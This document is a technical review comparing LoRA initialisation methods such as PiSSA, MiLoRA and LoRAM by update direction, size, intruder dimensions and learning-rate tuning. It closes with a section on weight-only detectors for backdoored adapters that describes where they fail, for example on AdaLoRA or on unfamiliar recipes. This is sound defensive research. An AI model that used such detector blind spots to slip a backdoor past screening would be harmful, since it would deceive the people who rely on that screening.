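The first-order formulas predict that an update is biased towards the directions in its starting factors, but they can't establish whether this bias persists through a full training run. The most direct measurement is in the MiLoRA paper, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on the same maths problems with LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA, then compared each net update with the base weight.

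### One query matrix, three methods

Training ran for about 74,000 steps, or three epochs over 395,000 examples in batches of 16. The learning rate peaked at 0.0003 and then declined linearly, so Adam could have moved an entry of a LoRA factor by about 11 in total if the entry's gradient never changed sign. That is hundreds of times the size of a typical entry in PiSSA's starting factors, so training could have moved the factors well away from their starting directions.

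The table gives results at rank 64 for the query matrix in layer 16. The first row is the norm of the base weight within the update's top 64 input and output directions. This norm would reach its maximum, 43.64, if those were also the base weight's top directions.

| | Random directions | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weight within the update's directions | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.86 | 17.57 |
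| Update within the same directions | – | 68.18 | 44.95 | 55.79 |
| Amplification factor (second row divided by first) | – | 37.46 | 24.17 | 3.18 |

LoRA's amplification factor, which is the size of the update divided by the size of the base weight within the update's directions, is 11.8 times PiSSA's. LoRA's update is only 1.22 times as large as PiSSA's, but the base weight is 9.65 times smaller within its directions (1.22 × 9.65 ≈ 11.8). All three updates are similar in size, differing by at most a factor of 1.52. Nearly all of the difference in amplification between LoRA and PiSSA comes from the directions of their updates.

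By contrast, the 1.55-fold difference between the factors for LoRA and MiLoRA comes almost entirely from update size, since their denominators differ by 2%. Wang and colleagues interpret MiLoRA's lower factor to mean that it has less effect on features already present in the base weight, but a smaller update in equally unremarkable directions would produce the same number. Part of the size difference may come from the scaling factor s, which was 2 for LoRA and 1 for the other two methods.

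PiSSA's denominator was about 12 times the value for random directions and 40% of the maximum, while the denominators for LoRA and MiLoRA were both about 1.2 times the random value. After 74,000 steps, PiSSA's update was still weighted heavily towards the principal components, though it had also moved well outside them.

Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on one feed-forward matrix in the same layer, the MLP down projection:

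| | Random directions | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base weight within the update's directions | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 6.98 |
| Update within the same directions | – | 77.02 | 56.61 | 74.34 |
| Amplification factor | – | 58.35 | 43.88 | 10.65 |

The pattern is the same but weaker. PiSSA's denominator is 6 times the random value and 21% of the maximum of 33.34. LoRA's factor is 5.5 times PiSSA's, but the two updates are within 4% of each other in size, so the denominator again accounts for almost all of the difference between the factors.

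### Principal and minor output directions

Neither table shows whether MiLoRA's update stayed near the minor components, because a denominator close to the random value is consistent with many directions. To test this, Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the update's top r output directions and three sets of directions from the base weight: its top r, its bottom r and r chosen at random. They averaged the results across layers and matrix types, so this evidence is much broader than the two tables.

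PiSSA's updates aligned closely with the top directions, and LoRA's and MiLoRA's did not. MiLoRA's aligned with the bottom directions, most clearly in the feed-forward matrices.

LoRA serves as a control here. With its usual initialisation, the update's output directions come from the gradient, so they are a fair guide to which output directions the task favours. LoRA's updates didn't favour the principal directions, but PiSSA's did on the same data, so that preference came from the method. The overlap was measured only for output directions, so it doesn't show how far each method's input directions had moved.

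The forgetting losses reported earlier, lowest for MiLoRA and highest for PiSSA, come from the same maths runs. They don't follow the order of update size in the query matrix, where PiSSA's update was smaller than LoRA's within its leading 64 directions. PiSSA's update can have another 64 directions, but their combined norm would have to be about 39 for its total to match LoRA's. Update size may still affect forgetting in other matrices, but there is no sign in the query matrix that PiSSA forgot more because it changed the weights more.

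All these measurements come from one model, LLaMA2-7B, and one kind of training data. The two tables cover two matrices in one layer and give a single value for each method, with no measure of variation between runs. The closest later measurements use reinforcement learning, which by itself affects an update's direction.

### Reinforcement learning and the principal directions

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the weight changes from RLVR with those from supervised fine-tuning, mostly in published models trained without adapters. A different group ran the seed experiments described earlier.

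Researchers measured how far training rotated the top singular directions of the base weights and how much it changed the singular values. One comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base with similar maths performance, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and rotated the top directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more.

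Less rotation could mean that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions or that it makes smaller changes. A small update can't rotate a matrix's principal directions far, whichever way it points. Zhu and colleagues prove that the sine of the rotation angle is at most the update's largest singular value divided by the gap between neighbouring singular values of the base weight.

In a second measurement, Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each base weight matrix from its top singular components and labelled the largest entries of the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed these entries less often than chance would predict, and changed small weights more often than chance would predict.

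Rounding complicates this comparison because the models store weights in bfloat16. An update of about 0.00006 can change a weight near 0.02, but a weight near 0.2 needs an update eight times as large. Principal weights tend to be large, so some of them may look unchanged only because of rounding. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding creates much of the apparent sparsity. Between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning, and raising the learning rate made most of that sparsity disappear. They argue that rounding amplifies an underlying preference for certain weights without causing it.

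Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they ran reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model while letting only some of the weights change, and tracked how far the model's outputs moved from the original model's. Progress was slowest when only the principal half of the weights could change. When they trained the non-principal weights together with the small ones, about 70% of the total, the run closely followed ordinary training and reached similar accuracy.

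The claim that supervised fine-tuning targets principal weights has less direct support. It rests partly on an example map of changed weights and partly on earlier work in which training only the principal weights was effective. Wang and colleagues' LoRA runs were also supervised, but their updates were not strongly aligned with the principal directions. The two findings concern different things, because a large matrix entry isn't a singular direction, but they are still a reason not to assume that every supervised update is principal.

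### PiSSA in the case study

If reinforcement learning changes weights mainly outside the principal directions, an adapter that starts in those directions should be poorly suited to it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing PiSSA with ordinary LoRA on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained for 200 steps at ranks 8, 32 and 64 and at learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001, then repeated the comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

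PiSSA gave no clear gain in any setting. At the higher learning rates it often collapsed early, while LoRA was more stable. Zhu and colleagues conclude that PiSSA forces updates into directions that reinforcement learning avoids.

PiSSA's larger steps could also cause a collapse at high learning rates, whatever their direction. LoRA-RLPO's gains in reinforcement learning support this explanation, because the method starts from the same principal input directions but without the singular values. Starting near the principal directions is therefore not enough to cause failure.

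### Two accounts of where MiLoRA goes

MiLoRA should avoid the conflict, since it starts from minor components. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found that it failed too. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on maths problems at rank 32 with a dozen methods. The original model averaged 40.5% on six benchmarks:

| Method | Average accuracy after training |
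|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |
| AdaLoRA | 44.2% |
| LoRA | 42.5% |
| MiLoRA | 18.0% |
| PiSSA | 0.2% |

They also measured how much of each update lay along each singular component of the base weight. Full fine-tuning spread its changes evenly, which suggests that reinforcement learning changes the principal components by roughly the share expected by chance, rather than strictly avoiding them. MiLoRA's update spiked sharply at the largest components, much like PiSSA's.

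This is the clearest reported case of training overriding the initialisation. MiLoRA can connect principal input directions to principal output directions only through the dB·dA term, so a spike between them means the factors had moved far from their initial values. Yin and colleagues argue that the smallest singular values, which set the size of MiLoRA's initialisation, are so close to zero that they hardly constrain training, and the gradient pulls the update towards the principal components.

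Zhang and colleagues, who developed LoRA-RLPO, dispute this. In the same model at rank 16, they found that MiLoRA's starting product had an average norm of 5.11, while the mean of the 16 smallest singular values ranged from 0.46 to 1.73 in the feed-forward matrices they examined. They also point out that ordinary LoRA's product starts at zero and yet trains stably.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite spectral pattern to Yin and colleagues. In six attention matrices, PiSSA's trained adapters were concentrated on the base weight's top singular components and MiLoRA's on the bottom ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that initialisation governs the whole course of training.

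But they computed these spectra from the stored product sBA, which shows this pattern even before training, and training was too short to hide it. A norm of 5.11 at rank 16 implies starting entries of roughly 0.03. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam would need about 3,000 updates in a constant direction to change these entries by their own size. The runs had at most 2,000 updates (500 steps with up to four each). The starting product would therefore dominate MiLoRA's spectrum, and PiSSA's even more, whatever the net update looked like.

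The two results may be compatible, because MiLoRA's stored product can remain mostly in the minor singular directions while the change that training made to it is mostly in the principal ones. Subtracting the starting product from Zhang and colleagues' adapters would test this. Yin and colleagues' spike comes from a run in which the model lost more than half its accuracy, so the spike could be a result of that collapse, and a successful MiLoRA run might not show it.

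### Intruder dimensions

The studies so far compare updates with directions the base weight already has, but an update can also add new ones. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, call these intruder dimensions and define them as singular vectors of the merged weight whose cosine similarity with every singular vector of the base weight is below a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. They usually looked for intruders among the merged weight's ten strongest output directions.

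A direction can be new in this sense even though the base weight's singular vectors span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector made of equal parts of all 4,096 singular vectors has a cosine similarity of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, with each one.

Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in LLaMA2-7B models trained with LoRA at ranks up to 256, but almost none after full fine-tuning. One maths adapter with rank 2,048 also had none. Larger learning rates produced more intruders. Fixing α at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank also produced more, even though accuracy on the training task was equivalent.

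Forgetting rose with the number of intruders, and an intervention suggests that intruders cause some of it. In a rank-256 maths adapter, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, while the forgetting that fine-tuning caused fell by a third. When they instead shrank neighbouring pretrained directions in smaller RoBERTa models, forgetting increased.

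The random seed barely changed the number of intruders across five RoBERTa runs. This fits the earlier derivation, because the search for intruders used output directions, which depend mainly on the gradient rather than the seed.

### A threshold for new directions

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, derived a formula for how strong an update must be to create an intruder. It assumes that the update's leading input and output directions are random relative to the base weight. Let p be the number of singular values of the base weight, and c the ratio of its shorter side to its longer side. Define

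φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²)

The critical strength is then

θ = 1/√(φ(z)·[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z])

with z just above the largest singular value σ₁. An intruder should appear when the update's largest singular value exceeds θ. For a square matrix c is 1, and the formula reduces to θ = 1/φ(z).

Suppose a square matrix has one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1. If z is 10.1, 1% above the largest singular value, θ is about 9.5, so a new direction needs to be nearly as strong as the strongest existing one. Raising 500 of the singular values from 1 to 9 lowers θ to about 3.4. An update can therefore disrupt a matrix with many strong components more easily than one with a single dominant component.

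Xie and Alanwar tested the formula by scaling trained updates up and down and recording when the first intruder appeared. Over 18 adapters and 9,840 layer scans, the prediction was within a factor of two in 82% of cases. Giving every layer its adapter's median threshold did slightly better, at 83%, but this requires running the scans first and can't distinguish between layers. Given one layer with an intruder and one without, the formula ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. Using σ₁ as the threshold was less accurate, at 71%, but ordered the layers slightly better.

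Real intruders appeared at updates typically 1.2 to 1.5 times weaker than predicted. Xie and Alanwar attribute this to two factors missing from the simple formula: trained directions aren't fully random, and any of an adapter's several components could cross the threshold first.

The formula also explains why full fine-tuning creates so few intruders. In two models, its updates spread over about 350 to 385 directions, and the strongest new direction typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA puts a comparable amount of change into at most r directions.

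The proportion of matrices with intruders depends heavily on the training settings. With Mistral-7B at rank 256, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in none of the matrices at a learning rate of 0.000025 and in all of them at 0.0008, on the same maths data. At a rate of 0.0002, the proportion ranged from 61% to 91% across four tasks. It also depended on the base model. With the same settings and maths data, 91% of Mistral's matrices had intruders, compared with none of OLMo-2's.

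### Intruders and non-standard starts

PiSSA and MiLoRA choose directions that already exist in the base weight, so one might expect them to prevent intruders. Xie and Alanwar tested this with artificial updates of equal norm in about 24 matrices. Concentrated updates in random directions created intruders in every matrix, at the predicted strength. Updates along the top singular components created none at any strength, because they only rescaled existing directions. Updates along weaker components produced a new leading singular value, but its direction was already in the base weight, so it didn't count as an intruder.

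Shuttleworth and colleagues tested PiSSA and AdaLoRA adapters on RoBERTa, using each method's default settings. Both had intruder dimensions, and PiSSA had many. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that PiSSA changes existing singular vectors more easily because it starts from them.

PiSSA's result is consistent with the artificial test, because PiSSA's updates can pair a principal input direction with a new output direction. Suppose training adds θuv₁ᵀ, where v₁ is the strongest input direction and u is perpendicular to the matching output direction u₁. The base component σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ then becomes (σ₁u₁ + θu)v₁ᵀ. The cosine similarity between the new output direction and u₁ is σ₁/√(σ₁² + θ²), which falls below 0.5 when θ exceeds about 1.73σ₁. If u also has only a small component along each of the other base directions, the result is an intruder. PiSSA's larger steps make a θ this large easier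 to reach.

Xie and Alanwar's own adapters used ordinary LoRA, LoRA with square-root scaling, or DoRA, and they also scanned six public adapters whose training recipes they didn't know. Neither study lists a MiLoRA or OLoRA adapter. The artificial updates along weaker components suggest that a MiLoRA update confined to its starting directions could dominate the merged weight's spectrum without producing any intruders.

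## Whether direction or size explains the gains

After a full training run, PiSSA's updates still favour the base weight's principal directions. If learning a task depended on those directions, PiSSA should outperform methods that start elsewhere, and if it depended on the minor directions, MiLoRA should. The PiSSA and MiLoRA papers both tested this and reached opposite conclusions.

### Opposite results from similar ablations

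Meng and colleagues started adapters from the principal, middle or minor singular components of three language models and trained them on maths problems. In every model, the principal components gave the lowest training loss and the highest accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaMA2-7B, with randomly chosen components in place of the middle ones:

| Starting components | GSM8K | MATH |
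|---|---|---|
| Principal | 60.7 | 14.6 |
| Random | 63.2 | 15.5 |
| Minor | 64.0 | 16.1 |

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the gap between random and minor components is about 11 questions, which could easily be due to chance. The gap between principal and minor components is about 44 questions.

Neither ablation separates the effect of direction from that of size, because choosing components with larger singular values also makes the starting factors larger. Accuracy therefore changed with starting size as well, rising with it in one paper and falling with it in the other.

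Wang and colleagues suspected that the training settings explained the disagreement. They trained all three methods on the same 100,000 maths examples for one epoch at rank 128, first with the PiSSA paper's settings and then with their own. The table gives the average of the GSM8K and MATH scores.

| Method | PiSSA paper's settings | MiLoRA paper's settings |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 23.6 | 33.7 |
| PiSSA | 29.4 | 30.8 |
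| MiLoRA | 22.6 | 35.1 |

PiSSA scored 6.8 points higher than MiLoRA under PiSSA's settings and 4.3 points lower under MiLoRA's. PiSSA's settings use a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128, while MiLoRA's use 0.0003 and 16. Training with MiLoRA's settings therefore has a learning rate 15 times as high and takes 8 times as many steps, so Adam could move each adapter entry about 120 times as far. The settings also differ in dropout, in which matrices have adapters and in LoRA's scaling factor, so it is unclear from this comparison which setting reversed the ranking.

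PiSSA scored 51.3 on GSM8K under both setups, while LoRA's score rose by 15.1 points and MiLoRA's by 18.6. PiSSA's score may have stayed the same because its best learning rate lies between those of the two setups, with one too low and the other too high.

PiSSA's advantage over LoRA at the low learning rate is reproducible, but its cause is disputed. On GSM8K at rank 128, three groups measured scores of 40 to 42 for LoRA and 51 to 53 for PiSSA.

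### The size account

*The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* attributes PiSSA's advantage to singular values acting as learning rates and extends this into a general argument about update size.

Its first result is that, under Adam, doubling a factor's starting values and learning rate while halving the scaling factor s leaves the merged weight unchanged at every step, apart from small numerical effects. Under plain gradient descent, the learning rate must quadruple instead. Ordinary LoRA starts B at zero, so doubling s has the same effect as doubling B's learning rate under Adam. In Wang and colleagues' own setup, LoRA had a larger s, which gave it the advantage of an effectively higher learning rate for B.

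The second result estimates how fast an update grows. Let a and b be the mean squared entries of A₀ and B₀. Early in training by gradient descent, the mean squared entry of the update grows at

k = r(na² + mb²)

times the rate for full fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA has a = 1/n and b = 0, so k is r/n. For the 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix in the earlier tables, that is 0.016 at rank 64. PiSSA's principal components raise k to at most 0.93 for the same matrix, about 60 times as much. The update's norm would then grow up to 7.7 times as fast as ordinary LoRA's. Adam narrows this gap but doesn't remove it.

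This derivation assumes that direction is unimportant, so it can't be used to show it. It treats every entry of the gradient as independent Gaussian noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, so any two starting subspaces with factors of the same size do equally well on average. Real gradients are larger in some directions than in others, and only an experiment can show whether a given initialisation captures those directions.

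### LoRAM, a start with size and no pretrained directions

To test the account, the paper introduces LoRAM, which builds both starting factors from sine waves of different frequencies, giving perpendicular directions unrelated to the base weight. LoRAM uses only the base weight's overall size, scaling the factors so that the squared norm of their product is log(r)/log(min(m, n)) times that of the base weight. It then subtracts this product from the frozen weight, as PiSSA does.

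The experiments used the PiSSA paper's learning rate and batch size. These are the GSM8K scores for LLaMA2-7B, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 31.51 | 40.27 |
| MiLoRA | 29.70 | 39.81 |
| OLoRA | 35.83 | 50.10 |
| PiSSA | 37.68 | 51.48 |
| LoRAM | 40.32 | 51.12 |
| LoRA with s = √r | 39.04 | 50.38 |

LoRAM matched or beat PiSSA without using any singular directions. The method in the last row keeps LoRA's usual random initialisation and only raises the scaling factor from 1 to √r. That change alone produced a larger gain than PiSSA at rank 16 and about 90% of PiSSA's gain at rank 128.

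LoRAM's starting product doesn't exactly match PiSSA's in size by default. For the query matrix at rank 64, LoRAM's formula sets the product's squared norm to 50% of the base weight's, compared with 20% for PiSSA. The paper therefore includes a closer control, which scales LoRAM's sine waves to match the size of another method's initialisation. The averages below cover two maths and two programming benchmarks at ranks 16 and 128.

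| Method whose size LoRAM copies | Original method | Sine waves of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| MiLoRA | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| PiSSA | 25.0 | 24.3 |
| LoRA-GA | 27.4 | 23.6 |

Replacing MiLoRA's directions with sine waves made no difference on average. The same change lowered PiSSA's score by 0.7 points, and the original PiSSA was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, so its directions may help slightly. The gap could also come from PiSSA's unequal singular values, since the sine waves all have the same weight.

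LoRA-GA is the clear exception, because replacing its starting directions at rank 16 lowered its GSM8K score from 45.7 to 30.9. It takes those directions from the SVD of a gradient computed on the task's own data. The paper counts the drop as further support for the size account, since LoRA-GA's directions maximise the size of the adapter's first gradients. But those gradients are large because the directions match the task. Direction therefore determines the size of the update in this case, and the result is evidence against the narrower claim that only the size of the starting factors matters.

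All these comparisons used the same low learning rate. Combining LoRAM with the larger scaling factor raised its average from 25.5 to 31.1, so even LoRAM's steps had been too small. The experiments therefore show which methods make the most progress at that rate, but not which would do best if the rate were tuned for each method.

### Tuning each method separately

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Learning Rate Matters*. They tested ordinary LoRA and nine variants on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, with s fixed at 1. They tried four learning rates per factor of ten, and for some combinations of model and task they also varied the batch size from 16 to 512 and the rank from 4 to 256.

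Their maths results for Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, reproduce the reversal that Wang and colleagues found. All these runs used rank 128:

| Learning rate and batch size | LoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002, batches of 128 | 6.95 | 9.57 | 11.80 |
| 0.0002, batches of 16 | 20.00 | 20.63 | 19.09 |
| 0.00036, batches of 16 | 19.93 | 19.40 | 16.10 |
| Best rate, batches of 64 | 20.46 | 20.03 | 20.68 |

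The first row uses the PiSSA paper's learning rate and batch size, and PiSSA scores highest. The next two rows use one rate below the MiLoRA paper's 0.0003 and one above it, and PiSSA scores lowest in both. In the final row, each method uses its own best rate (0.00063 for LoRA, 0.00036 for MiLoRA and 0.0002 for PiSSA). The three scores then differ by at most 0.65 points, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.8 across runs for LoRA and PiSSA.

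The other models gave similar results. On maths with Qwen3-0.6B, the ten methods' best scores fell within 0.84 points of each other, with OLoRA lowest. Lee and colleagues compared LoRA with four variants, including PiSSA and MiLoRA, on the Llama-2 models. The best and worst methods differed by 0.43 points on maths and 1.75 on programming with the 7-billion-parameter model, and by 1.81 on maths with the 13-billion-parameter model.

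Some differences remained after tuning. On maths tasks with Gemma, PiSSA trailed LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, then led by 0.22 at rank 128 and 0.33 at rank 256. MiLoRA tended to show the opposite pattern, with its advantage at low ranks. The starting directions may therefore matter a little at low ranks, but which initialisation does better depends on the rank.

Lee and colleagues also explain why the best learning rates differ. They measured the loss's curvature at the start of training by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A large step in a steeply curved direction overshoots the minimum, so higher curvature requires a lower learning rate. In Qwen3-0.6B's query matrices, PiSSA's curvature was about 10 times LoRA's, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. MiLoRA's curvature was about twice LoRA's, and its best learning rate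 was 3.2 times lower.

This fits the explanation based on size. The loss depends on B through the product BA₀, so the curvature with respect to B grows with the square of A₀'s magnitude. OLoRA puts all the magnitude in A₀, so it should have higher curvature than PiSSA when the singular values are large. Lee and colleagues measured its curvature at up to 100 times LoRA's. The match between curvature and learning rates is only approximate, since the classical theory describes gradient descent and the experiments used Adam.

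If PiSSA does better because it takes larger steps, a higher learning rate should give ordinary LoRA much the same gain, and in these experiments it did. Few earlier papers could have detected this. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants, including those that introduced PiSSA, MiLoRA and OLoRA, and found that 46 had tried fewer than three learning rates for ordinary LoRA.

### When direction does matter

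Subedi and colleagues argue that these results don't cover cases where labelled examples are scarce and the starting subspace already captures the structure of the task. They propose that starting directions matter in those cases. Their largest gains came with 64 examples or fewer, whereas Lee and colleagues used at least 5,000 when they varied the amount of data.

They measure the match between subspace and task with an alignment coefficient, ρ. For a classification task, they average the model's activations within each class and ask how much of the variation among these averages lies inside the subspace:

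ρ = Tr(UᵀΣU) / Tr(Σ)

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and Σ is the covariance of the class averages, weighted by class size. With two classes, ρ depends only on the difference between their averages. If that difference is (0.6, 0.8) and the subspace is the first axis, ρ is 0.36.

The coefficient ρ matters because the first update lies entirely in the row space of A₀. Under some simplifying assumptions, Subedi and colleagues prove that the squared gradient for B is proportional to the class variation inside that space. For a given size of A₀, a subspace with a higher ρ therefore reduces the loss faster in the first step.

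PivotLoRA, their activation-based method described earlier, uses the directions in which activations vary most across the training examples. Across seven classification tasks with 64 examples each, ρ correlated with PivotLoRA's gain over LoRA at 0.93, and the correlation stayed between 0.87 and 0.96 when they left out any one task. Seven tasks is a small sample, but randomly assigning the gains to tasks would rarely produce a correlation this strong (p = 0.002).

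The gains shrank as the amount of data grew:

| Model and training data | Mean gain over LoRA, points | Settings won |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 16 to 64 examples | 6.9 | 18 of 18 |
| BERT-base, 128 or 256 examples | 3.2 | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-base, full datasets | 0.4 | 3 of 6 |
| Llama 7B and 8B, 64 examples | 3.8 | 5 of 5 |
| Llama 7B and 8B, 256 examples | 0.4 | 2 of 5 |

These gains come from the whole method, which also replaces A's rows partway through training and, in the classification runs, gives B an average learning rate 16 times A's. TT-PCA, a version that keeps the activation-based initialisation but never replaces A's rows, gives better evidence about the effect of direction. With 64 examples, it averaged 0.546 over six tasks, compared with 0.488 for LoRA. Larger first steps can't explain this lead, because TT-PCA's A₀ was about 70 times smaller than LoRA's in these runs, so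 its first steps should have been smaller even with the higher learning rate for B.

The learning rate still accounts for much of the gap. On three of the tasks, LoRA averaged about 0.49 at the shared rate and 0.622 after a learning-rate sweep. In the same sweep, TT-PCA reached 0.655 and PivotLoRA 0.667. LoRA+, which starts randomly and uses the same 16-fold ratio of learning rates, reached 0.636. After tuning, the activation directions may therefore be only about 0.02 better than random ones.

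Subedi and colleagues' own control suggests a much larger effect. With the same learning rates as TT-PCA, a random start scored 0.571 on SST-2, compared with 0.769 for TT-PCA. But ordinary LoRA scored 0.652 on that task at the shared rate, so those learning rates were probably poorly suited to a random start.

The size of the initialisation also mattered in these experiments. The classification code stored A in a way that made ordinary LoRA's random initialisation about ten times as large as the standard one. With the standard size, LoRA's average for 64 examples fell from 0.488 to 0.438, close to PiSSA's 0.426. PiSSA beat LoRA with the larger initialisation in only 2 of 30 settings, but much of that deficit is due to the size of LoRA's initialisation.

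The evidence that direction explains the gains is clearest for PivotLoRA and LoRA-GA, which both take their initial directions from the task's data. PiSSA and MiLoRA use only the base weight, so they start with the same directions for every task. These experiments do not show that directions from the base weight are reliably better than random ones once each method has a suitable learning rate.

### Equal scores, different updates

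If several starting subspaces lead to nearly the same accuracy, success on a task doesn't determine the update's spectrum. For instance, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the two inputs are equal on every example in the task. The updates (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) then all add the same amount to the output, but their singular values are 2, 2 and 1.41, and the first two have perpendicular input directions. Which update training produces therefore depends on the starting factors and the optimiser.

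The measurements from LLaMA2-7B suggest that something similar happens in real models, since PiSSA's update overlapped strongly with the principal directions while LoRA's and MiLoRA's didn't. But those adapters weren't equally accurate. PiSSA scored 58.2 on GSM8K, LoRA 60.6 and MiLoRA 63.5, at a learning rate that was probably too high for PiSSA. Lee and colleagues brought the methods to nearly equal accuracy but reported the curvature of the loss rather than the spectra of the updates, and the LoRAM experiments measured the size of the updates but not their directions. The conclusion therefore combines separate studies. A direct test would measure the spectra of separately tuned adapters with equal scores.

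Equal accuracy doesn't prove equal behaviour either. In the example, the three updates add 2, 0 and 1 to the output for the input (1, 0). Subedi and colleagues found a real case on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. With one random seed, LoRA and PivotLoRA each answered 457 of 687 questions correctly, but each got 98 right that the other got wrong. Two LoRA runs with different seeds might disagree as often, so the disagreement can't be attributed to the starting directions.

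Lee and colleagues note that adapters can also differ in forgetting, in ways that benchmark accuracy doesn't measure. PiSSA's forgetting loss was more than twice MiLoRA's in the LLaMA2-7B runs, but a learning rate that suited PiSSA better might have reduced it. Without measurements at each method's best learning rate, it remains unclear whether equally accurate adapters with different initialisations forget different amounts.

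## What an adapter's spectrum can show about its training

People who download an adapter get its weights but usually not its training data, so researchers have begun to judge adapters from their weights alone. One use is screening for backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the training method also shapes the spectrum, a screening tool that relies on the spectrum could flag a harmless adapter because it was trained with an unfamiliar method.

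### Detectors that use only the weights

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, introduced a detector that never runs the model. It takes an adapter's updates to the query, key, value and output matrices of attention layer 21 and computes five statistics for each:

- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the sum of singular values
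- the entropy of all the shares
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from the resulting 20 numbers. It was 100% accurate on unseen adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. An earlier version, from February 2026, added the four updates together before computing the statistics and classified 97 of 100 unseen Llama adapters correctly.

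All the adapters had rank 16, and the unseen ones differed from the training ones only in their random seeds. The paper doesn't state the initialisation, α or learning rate, and it doesn't test adapters for which these differ. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also tried ranks 8 and 32, and found clean and backdoored adapters about as separable as at rank 16. But they only compared adapters of equal rank, so their results don't show whether a detector fitted at rank 16 would work at rank 8.

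The base model affected the statistics more than the backdoor did. In a separate analysis of 2,104 adapters, the average cosine similarity was 0.32 between adapters with the same base model and −0.15 between those with different ones.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) separated backdoored adapters from clean ones using a simpler statistic, how much the norm of the update varies from matrix to matrix. Among 34 adapters of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones.

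An adapter's spectrum can carry information about its training when the recipe is fixed. A detector that works for one recipe may or may not work on adapters from another.

### Adapters from other recipes

In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested the original five-statistic form of the February detector on a public library of Llama-2-7B adapters, which contains only query and value updates. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). The average AUROC was 0.48 when they trained the detector on one type of attack and tested it on another, and 0.47 when they trained it on three types and tested it on a fourth.

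For three of the four attack types, the AUROC was only 0.41, 0.45 and 0.64 even when the training and test adapters had the same type of attack, so unfamiliar attacks don't fully explain these results. The five statistics may have held little information about these adapters, perhaps because they covered only one layer and two of the four matrices. The revised detector, which keeps the matrices separate, might do better.

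Pitzalis and colleagues' backdoor detector computes 16 statistics for each attention head in every layer. Its AUROC was at least 0.96 on every rank they left out of training, from 8 to 2,048, and at least 0.99 on LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA when they left out each method in turn. On AdaLoRA it was 0.26, so the detector usually rated clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

*PEFTGuard* (2024), which introduced the library, reports an even clearer reversal. Its detector is a neural network that takes the updates themselves as input. When trained on ordinary LoRA adapters, it had an AUROC of 0.000 on AdaLoRA, meaning that every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Training it on AdaLoRA adapters instead raised the AUROC to 1.000, so the AdaLoRA weights did contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

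Both papers suggest that AdaLoRA's changing ranks are responsible. But AdaLoRA also starts from a different initialisation than ordinary LoRA and limits how fast its singular values can grow, so these tests can't isolate the effect of pruning. QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA normally use ordinary LoRA's initialisation. Neither paper tested PiSSA, MiLoRA or OLoRA adapters.

### Checks and the errors they remove

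| Check | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| Subtract the starting product | Counting part of the base weight as learned |
| Include the scaling factor s | Comparing updates at the wrong size |
| Compare with the subspace the start favours, as well as a random one | Attributing the method's directions to the task |
| Repeat with several seeds | Treating an accident of one run as a pattern |
| Train a control on shuffled labels or unrelated data, with the same recipe | Attributing to the task what any training would produce |
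| For AdaLoRA, vary the budget and the importance score | Treating a preset total, or the score's own bias, as the task's needs |

The scaling factor is easy to overlook because it comes from the settings file rather than from the matrices B and A. Omitting it leaves the directions and the effective rank unchanged but gives the wrong singular values and norms. The formulas in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' paper and in Lelle's use BA alone.

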